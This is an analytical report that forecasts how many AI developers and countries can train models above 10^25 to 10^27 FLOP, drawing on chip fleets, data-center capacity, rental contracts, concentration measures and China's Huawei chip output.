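Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work because it would help show how competitive AI development will become. One shortcut is to divide the number of models by the average number per developer. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 each. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers.

That is probably too many, because the ratio keeps rising:

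| Threshold and date | Models | Developers | Models per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, end of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 10^25, end of 2024 | 21 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 10^25, mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2.75 |
| 10^26, mid-2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^26, late 2026 | 8 | about 4 | about 2 |

For each threshold, the ratio of models to developers starts near 1, when a few developers have each passed it once. The ratio then rises because the same developers pass the threshold again with almost every major model but are counted only once. Developers that stop training large models, as Inflection AI did, slow the rise a little because they stay in the count and add no more models.

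The number of models per developer also varies widely. OpenAI has eight models on the mid-2025 list, Google six and Anthropic five, so three developers account for 19 of the 33. The other nine average about 1.6 each. A new Chinese or Middle Eastern developer would probably start with one model, while another year of OpenAI releases might add several models without adding a developer.

The number of new models per new developer is a better guide. By release date, there were 17 new models and 8 new developers in 2024, or 2.1 models per developer. In the first half of 2025 there were 12 new models and only 1 new developer. If Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models is right and the remaining 132 arrive at the 2025 ratio, about 11 more developers will pass 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 23 by the end of 2028. At the 2024 ratio, the total would be 74. Half a year with one new developer is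 very little evidence, but the forecast of 165 models is compatible with anything from fewer than 25 developers to more than 70.

The difference between the number of models and the number of developers matters to people planning for regulation. The drafters of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The mid-2025 list had 12 developers, still within that range, even though the number of models had grown eightfold in a year and a half.

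Forecasters could also estimate the number of frontier developers by assessing each potential newcomer separately. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has assessed new AI labs such as Reflection AI individually, counting a model as frontier if it ranks among the top five. It describes its confidence intervals as very wide.

### A forecast of frontier labs

An earlier public forecast of the number of organizations comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked users in May 2023, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* The median was 5.2 labs when 27 people had answered, and 6 by late 2025, when 67 had. The middle half of the forecast ran from 4.6 to 8.1, according to the page for a related Metaculus question, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023).

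The related question's definition of a frontier lab depended on training compute. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the four frontier labs as of April 2023. It also lists Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among the organizations that would join them if they increased their training compute about tenfold.

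Two other questions indicate how high the bar was for counting as a frontier lab. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved yes on September 6, 2023, the day the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B. If that model settled the question, a lab could qualify with less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved yes in May 2024.

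Five labs met this report's near-frontier definition at the end of 2025: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The early median forecast of 5.2 was almost exactly right, and the later one of 6 was close. If the later forecast had been for the number of developers that would have passed 10^25 FLOP, it would have been less than half the true number.

It was harder to foresee which labs would be near the frontier than how many. Of the four labs that the Manifold copy lists as possible newcomers, only Meta was near the frontier at the end of 2025. xAI, which had the largest known training run by then, appears in neither group.

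Metaculus forecasters have become more doubtful about newcomers. In late 2025, they gave a 45% chance that two or three new labs would become leading labs before 2030 and within two years of being founded, and a 41% chance that none or one would. By June 2026, they gave two or three labs a 33% chance and none or one a 50% chance.

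## Firms with enough chips, and whether capacity is concentrating

In mid-2026, at least five AI developers had enough chips to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and at least nine could have completed one of 10^26. But outsiders know of only about four developers that have passed 10^26. The five leading labs have chip fleets of fairly similar size, and together they use a growing share of the world's chips.

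### From chips to run size

An H100 does about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. At 35% utilization, one chip running for 100 days performs

(9.9×10^14) × 0.35 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.0×10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 3,300 H100s, a run of 10^26 about 33,000, and a run of 10^27 about 330,000.

These numbers are sensitive to the assumptions. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, changing one assumption at a time gives:

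| Assumption | H100s needed for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 35% utilization, 16-bit precision, 100 days | 33,000 |
| 20% utilization | 59,000 |
| 50% utilization | 23,000 |
| 8-bit precision, at twice the speed | 17,000 |
| 30 days | 111,000 |
| 270 days | 12,000 |

A developer needs about 195,000 chips to finish training in 30 days at 20% utilization, but only about 4,300 to finish in 270 days at 50% utilization with 8-bit precision. Of these factors, training time makes the most difference and is the easiest for a developer to change, up to the economic limit of about nine months.

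The number of chips a run needs also depends on the type of training. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilization for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower memory and connections. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the chips spend much of their time generating those attempts. If half the compute of a 10^26 run went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization, the run would need about 75,000 H100s instead of 33,000. As developers move more compute into post-training, a given fleet will produce smaller runs than the simple conversion implies.

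Denain and Wu assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those rates, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12 to $24 million. The cost rises in proportion to compute, so a run of 10^27 FLOP costs $1.2 to $2.4 billion. Building a data center that could do the larger run in 100 days would cost about $17 billion, if it cost as much per chip as Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI estimates that site's capital cost at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

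### How many firms have enough?

Nobody keeps a full register of AI clusters. The closest thing is a dataset in which Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest data centers and lists their owners and users. It covers well under half of the world's AI chips, so counts based on it are minimums. By mid-June 2026, six sites had at least 330,000 H100-equivalents:

| Site | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents |
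|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 740,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |

(SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI. Cursor is a coding company that SpaceX also bought.)

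Google is missing only because it spreads its chips over many sites. Its largest site on the list, in Pryor, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Three others close together around Omaha had about 380,000 combined, so Google could do a 10^27 run if it divided the work among nearby sites.

Five developers have enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Including Microsoft and Amazon would bring the number to seven, but they rent much of their computing capacity to OpenAI and Anthropic.

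Lowering the cutoff to 33,000 H100-equivalents adds the sites of Alibaba and two cloud companies, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, as well as at least one startup, Reflection AI. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX has agreed to rent chips to Reflection for $150 million a month. If Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google does in a similar deal with SpaceX, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10^26 FLOP in about ten weeks. At least nine developers can therefore do a run of this size: the seven above, Alibaba and Reflection. This count excludes the cloud companies because they don't compete with the leading labs on models.

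A list of large data centers doesn't help much in counting who could train a model with 10^25 FLOP, because the 3,300 chips needed fit in an ordinary data center. At the end of 2025, everyone outside the five largest cloud and internet companies owned roughly 6 million H100-equivalents in total, or about 1,700 times the number needed. That multiple is only an upper limit on how many of these organizations could do such a run, since many of the chips belong to a few owners or are in use for other work. Budgets are more informative. According to Denain and Wu, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, which would pay for 6 to 12 runs of 10^25 FLOP. MiniMax is not one of the largest AI companies, so dozens of firms, and perhaps far more, could probably afford one run.

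| Run completed in 100 days | H100s | Rental cost | Developers with enough chips, mid-2026 | Developers known or estimated to have done one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | $12–24 million | probably dozens or more | 13 or more |
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | $120–240 million | at least 9 | about 4 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 330,000 | $1.2–2.4 billion | 5 to 7 | at most 2 |

The number of sites large enough for a given run has grown quickly. In August 2024 the largest site in Epoch AI's data had 80,000 H100-equivalents and would have needed more than 13 months to do 10^27 FLOP. The capacity of the largest site has since doubled every seven months, or about 3.3x a year. The compute used in the largest runs grew faster after 2020, by an average of 5x a year, so developers that want to continue that trend will have to train for longer, use lower precision or combine sites.

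### The five largest fleets

Epoch AI has estimated the total computing capacity that five American labs used for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column shows how large a training run each lab could do in 100 days with a tenth of its chips.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth | Run on a tenth of the 2025 fleet (FLOP) |
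|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5x | 5.2×10^26 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8x | 4.7×10^26 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7x | 3.6×10^26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0x | 3.0×10^26 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0x | 1.8×10^26 |

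By the median estimates, OpenAI's fleet is the largest of the five and is 2.8 times the size of SpaceXAI's, the smallest. All five are therefore within half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) of the largest. This is uncertain, because the ratio would be 4 if OpenAI's fleet were at the top of its interval and SpaceXAI's at the bottom of its own.

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed its total electrical power, and Epoch AI estimated its chip count from that figure, using the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% lower than the power-based estimate. SpaceX has published chip counts and power figures for its main sites, but two Epoch AI pages still give slightly different totals, 615,000 and 635,000.

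The Anthropic figure starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an incentive to make Anthropic look small, but the estimate is plausible. Two Amazon sites probably supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, and it rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025 as OpenAI did, which suggests a smaller fleet unless its capacity arrived late in the year or cost less.

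The Google and Meta figures depend mostly on how each company divides its chips. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used 46% of them (interval 32 to 67%). For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that about half of 1.7 million H100-equivalents went to the Superintelligence Labs and most of the rest to the systems that choose posts and ads. It describes this split as rough.

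The list may also be incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest American developers so far, and Epoch AI says it knows little about the internal AI work of Microsoft and Amazon, either of which could have a lot of compute.

### Why the fleets are closer in size than the runs

The same labs differ much more in the size of their largest known runs. In September 2025, xAI's largest known run was about ten times the size of Google's or Meta's, although xAI had the fewest chips. Missing disclosure explains much of the difference for Google, and the rest of the difference comes from how labs divide up their chips.

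xAI put an unusually large share of its capacity into single runs. Its Colossus 1 site had about 200,000 H100-class chips by February 2025, and a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4, would occupy all of them for about 84 days. Meta did the opposite. It had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its leading models but used only 32,000 for Llama 4 Behemoth, about an eighth of the lab's total at the end of 2024.

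Most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. OpenAI's figure of about 10% for 2024 was for one company in one year, so Denain and Wu looked for others. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), had disclosed their compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted them to dollars:

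cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They compared the total with a year's research spending, shifted one quarter earlier than the model releases because a developer pays for most of the work before a model comes out.

| Company | Yearly spending on research compute | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
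| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, on generating training data, and on models they never released. The pattern is similar across the three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others.

Data from three companies can't settle whether followers spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. They might, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. A follower would then need a smaller fleet to match a given run, and comparing fleets would underestimate followers. MiniMax's share fits this argument, but Z.ai's doesn't. Even MiniMax's figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training the share falls to 12.2%, though that is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't remove the rest of Hailuo's research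 spending from the total.

These are shares of spending. The shares of computation are probably somewhat higher, because chips are busier during a final run than during experiments, which involve more waiting, failed jobs and debugging.

Inference takes another large part of a fleet. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI. If final runs took 10% of the research half, they used about 5% of the whole. On OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, a 5% share would be about 84,000 H100-equivalents running all year, or 9×10^26 FLOP for all final runs combined. A run as large as GPT-6 Astra's, at nearly 10^27 FLOP, would have taken slightly more than that share provides in a year. The fleet has grown since then, and OpenAI can give a single run a larger share.

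A lab's ordinary training runs are therefore much smaller than its chips allow. SpaceXAI or Meta could do the largest training run in the world by pausing other work for a few months, while OpenAI would have to pause much less. A large fleet of chips lets a lab train a big model without giving up experiments or customers.

### Owning, renting and using chips

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Their own chip designs, especially Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, probably account for much of the increase. Purchases from Nvidia may not explain it, because Nvidia has repeatedly said since 2024 that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

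AI labs rank differently by the chips they own and by the compute they use. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other firm, but about half of its AI compute served its cloud business. OpenAI owned almost no chips but probably used slightly more compute than Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI before its sale as the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the chips it used.

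Anthropic rents on a huge scale. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its reliance on renting may change somewhat, since *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company plans to set up its own data centers.

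A firm that rents chips on a long contract can plan a training run almost as if it owned them. It can't do so if the provider can end the rental on short notice, and a provider that also trains models has a reason to take the chips back.

#### SpaceX as a supplier to its rivals

SpaceX is the clearest case of a firm that has enough chips to compete at the frontier and rents them to competitors. In May 2026 it leased Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Google, another competitor, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI estimates to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

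Anthropic later signed a second lease. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, estimates that the two leases together cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end the first lease on 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the second from March 2027. SpaceX could therefore take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity within a few months, before all the replacement capacity arrives.

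How much compute the leases leave for SpaceXAI depends on prices that the companies haven't fully disclosed. If Anthropic and Reflection AI pay the same rate as Google, the leases will cover about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at full delivery. Epoch AI forecasts that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million by early 2027, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to nearly 2.1 million. SpaceXAI would keep about 800,000, only 30% more than it had at the end of 2025, while its rivals expect to multiply their fleets.

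The rate Google pays SpaceX for compute works out to about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times what long contracts cost in August 2025. Parekh reported in October that SpaceX had made its first profit as a public company, driven by its AI business. A firm with chips can now earn a lot without having one of the best models, so counting every owner of a large cluster as a competitor overestimates how many labs will use such clusters for large training runs.

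Google is in a similar position with more at stake. It supplies Anthropic, one of DeepMind's main rivals, and DeepMind can't use the chips that Google rents out. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, plus $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

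### Is capacity concentrating?

A standard way to measure concentration is the effective number of firms, the number of equal-sized firms that would be equally concentrated:

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

At the end of 2025, the five labs' shares of their combined capacity were 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.222, which gives an effective number of 4.5 labs, compared with 4.6 at the end of 2024. Concentration among these labs hardly changed during the year, while their total capacity grew more than fourfold. Relative to OpenAI's capacity, Anthropic's rose from about half to about two thirds, and SpaceXAI's fell from about half to about a third.

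No single lab appears to dominate the group, even allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With Google at the top of its interval and the other four at the bottom, the effective number is still 3.6. Moving Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the 2025 figures lowers the effective number only from 4.5 to 4.3, although the deal is one of the largest between labs so far.

The result can't exceed 5, since the calculation includes only five labs. If Microsoft and Amazon each had a lab with as many chips as SpaceXAI, it would be 6. The result is therefore a better measure of how evenly matched these labs are than of how many serious competitors exist.

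The effective number for the same five labs is about 2.9 when calculated from known training runs instead of fleets, using the September 2025 figures, because Grok 4 accounts for more than half of the combined compute. Using the middle of the forum estimate for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later that year, raises the number to 3.9. A single large run or a missing estimate can change this figure a lot, so the fleet figures are a better guide to how many labs could compete.

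#### The five labs against the rest of the world

The five labs' combined share of the world's chips has risen. At the end of 2025 they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide. That estimate assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to use. If the world's operating capacity tripled during 2025, as its total stock did, the labs' share at the end of 2024 was about 27%.

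Both shares are rough estimates. If chips take six months to install, only about 12 million were in operation at the end of 2025, and the labs' share would be higher, although the estimates for Google and Meta would also fall. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran smaller developers' models, freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for video, biology and robotics, among other things.

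OpenAI and Anthropic are the main reason for the increase. OpenAI's capacity grew about 17-fold in two years, or roughly 4x a year, and Anthropic's probably grew faster. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading labs went from 20% of the world's compute to about 80% within five years. On the estimates above, OpenAI and Anthropic started from about 18%, and the time to reach 80% depends heavily on small differences in growth:

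| Growth of the two labs | Growth of world compute | Years from 18% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4x a year | 3x a year | 5.2 |
| 4x | 2.6x | 3.5 |
| 3x | 2.6x | 10.4 |
| 3x | 3x | never |

World capacity grew 2.6x over the past year, which makes the faster path more likely if the labs keep growing at 4x. But Google and Meta need their chips for search, advertising and their own models, and are unlikely to give most of them up. The two labs would therefore probably slow down well before reaching 80%.

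### Spending and capacity in late 2026

The two labs' spending has continued to grow quickly. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

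Normally, tripling spending would more than triple capacity, because new chips do more per dollar. That is less certain in 2026 because rental prices have risen and Anthropic has bought a lot of expensive short-term capacity. According to the filing that Cape Fear Advisors read, this short-term capacity cost $5.0 billion for the quarter, which would be about half of Anthropic's compute spending if both figures are for the same quarter. At $1.50 an hour per H100-equivalent, $40 billion a year rents about 3 million H100-equivalents. At the $4.50 that Google pays SpaceX, it rents about 1 million, fewer than Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

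Power gives a better idea of capacity. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and expected their computing capacity to grow about fourfold. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic a similar number. If their combined capacity grew fourfold while the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share of world compute would rise from 18% to about 28% in one year.

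Supply has kept growing too. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data center, and Epoch AI had projected in its site data that Prometheus and Stargate Abilene would each have about a million H100-equivalents by November. A site with a million H100-equivalents could perform 10^27 FLOP in about a month.

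Both labs have also signed contracts for much more. OpenAI raised its planned compute spending by more than 40% between February and July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The plan runs through 2030, according to *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026). *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI leased a campus planned for 10 gigawatts, over five times its total power at the end of 2025. OpenAI also buys from smaller suppliers. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) described a six-year contract for 457 megawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor.

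Anthropic's obligations totaled $900.9 billion in a November 10 filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This total is a poor measure of its current capacity, because the contracts run for up to two decades and Anthropic pays its cloud suppliers only as they deliver. Cape Fear Advisors also notes that $213.8 billion of the commitments in an earlier version of the filing were conditional or could be canceled. The $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing, is a more useful figure. It is nearly 1.8 times Anthropic's current yearly rate of compute spending, so the company has already committed to substantial growth.

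Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers would invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, which still wouldn't meet demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* found that their total investment was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They can borrow to keep investing, but they can't increase investment much faster than revenue forever.

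### Can new developers still get chips?

xAI was founded in 2023 and had about 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, almost as many as Anthropic. It shows how quickly a well-funded newcomer could catch up at the time. Matching the leaders now would take several million H100-equivalents, and a one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Newcomers can avoid that cost by renting. Reflection AI's lease costs $1.8 billion a year, so investors or lenders are still willing to support a startup that needs frontier-scale hardware. The lease provides an estimated 46,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP but less than 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai also raised money on the stock market in 2026, but their budgets are better suited to runs of 10^25 FLOP.

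A company can borrow more easily when large suppliers back it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for a building program that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for Google's TPUs, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such promise and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected part, though the rate is higher partly because the unprotected debt is repaid later. Another $15.2 billion went to data centers, with conditional support from Google.

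Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance won't be the first limit on the leading labs. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Startups may find it harder to borrow, because lenders were relying on Anthropic's rapid growth and on suppliers that profit when it expands, and a newcomer with little revenue may have neither.

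Whether newcomers need that much money depends on how models develop. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how much a competitive model costs and how interchangeable models become. If costs fall sharply, more developers catch up and a lead in chips matters less. But only companies with access to enormous amounts of capital stay at the frontier if larger training runs keep producing better models. Gahntz expects suppliers of chips and computing capacity to do well in all four markets. Ownership of those chips and that capacity is already more concentrated than it was in 2024.

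## States with enough chips

Only the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia have developers on record with a model trained using at least 10^25 FLOP, and only the United States has any at 10^26 FLOP or more. China also has enough chips for runs of that larger size, probably for several at once, and Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were each due to receive enough for one such run.

### Whose chips count?

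A state might be "able to train" a model in three senses: its government has enough chips, a company based in the country has enough chips, wherever they are, or there are enough chips on its territory, whoever uses them.

Hardly any state has enough chips if only those the government itself owns count. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues had found by April 2024, government institutions developed two, and companies without academic partners developed 71. None of the 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP is a government agency. Saudi Arabia comes closest, because the state controls Aramco.

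People usually count states by the companies based there, since most developers are easy to assign to a country. But a developer can rent chips abroad. Mistral would have needed about 7,000 H100s for 100 days to train its largest listed model, and those chips could have been anywhere. Some developers also span countries. Epoch AI assigned DeepMind's models to the United Kingdom until April 2023, when the lab merged with another Google team, and has classified them as multinational since.

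The territorial count depends on where companies build clusters. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. It also reports that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. A cluster there may serve customers on another continent, but the host government could still inspect the site or cut off its power, so territory matters a lot for enforcing an international agreement.

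### Countries at each level

The 81 models that Rahman and colleagues listed came from 18 countries. American organizations developed 43 of them, Chinese organizations 19 and British organizations 6. Ten were each developed in a single other country, and three were international collaborations. At most 13 countries can therefore have produced a model of this size on their own, and at least 5 of the 18 are included only because they took part in a collaboration. Far more than 18 countries must have had an organization that could afford a run of 10^23 FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at the time.

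For the higher thresholds, sorting the developers in the earlier counts by headquarters gives these numbers of countries:

| Date | Countries at 10^25 or more | At 10^26 or more | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Late 2026 | at least 4 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 13 developers above 10^25 FLOP are American and four are Chinese. The other two are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. Aramco is so close to the threshold that if its compute was slightly overestimated, the number of countries with a developer above the threshold would fall from four to three.

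The number of countries with a developer near the frontier rose and fell with the number of such developers. Grok-3 raised the threshold in February 2025, and France and Saudi Arabia no longer met it. On Epoch AI's dated list, China still met it through Zhipu AI, which cleared it by about 3%, until Grok 4 raised the threshold again. Counting Google DeepMind as partly British would add the United Kingdom.

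### What China's largest sites could train

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has a campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that is one of the country's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite images. They used the cooling units at each building to work out how much heat could be removed, and so how much power the computers could draw. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

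They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center.

At the 35% utilization used for American fleets, Horinger could do 2.4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Huawei's chips probably do worse than that. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes 30% utilization, which Huawei reported for a run on roughly 6,000 chips. It also assumes that a large Ascend cluster makes progress only 40 to 75% of the time, because of failures, restarts and communication delays.

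| Assumptions for Horinger | Run in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 35% utilization, no lost time | 2.4×10^26 |
| 30% utilization, progress 75% of the time | 1.6×10^26 |
| 30% utilization, progress 40% of the time | 8×10^25 |

So Horinger can do a training run of roughly 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, would take more than 13 months even on the most favorable of these assumptions, well past the nine-month economic limit. On the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could do 3.4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

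But Horinger is growing quickly. It had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 104,000 by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. At that size it could do 10^27 FLOP in about eight months if nothing went wrong. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost so far at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's New Carlisle site.

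Cottier and Bye found two other large sites in China that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, one run by VNET in Ulanqab and another Huawei site in Wuhu. China therefore probably has at least three sites in the 10^26 class.

China's total stock of chips is much larger than the stock at any of these sites. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of its 910B chips, nominally equivalent to roughly 900,000 H100s. If they were all in one place and ran at 35% utilization, they could perform 2.8×10^27 FLOP in 100 days, more than any known training run. But they are spread over many owners and sites, and much of their time goes to serving users. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) made the same point about an earlier, smaller stock shared by dozens of developers.

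### How many chips China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor to supply it with data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 750,000 use slower memory.

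| Scenario | Huawei's yearly output (H100-equivalents) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because it would require more than $40 billion of memory in a year. As Chinese memory production grows, the speed of Huawei's chips becomes a bigger problem than the supply of memory. Nvidia will have about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from 2.7 times to 9 times.

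Other forecasts are lower. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. At about 2.5 H100s per B300, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire expected Huawei's 2026 output to be under 3% of Nvidia's in the median case and 4% in a very aggressive one.

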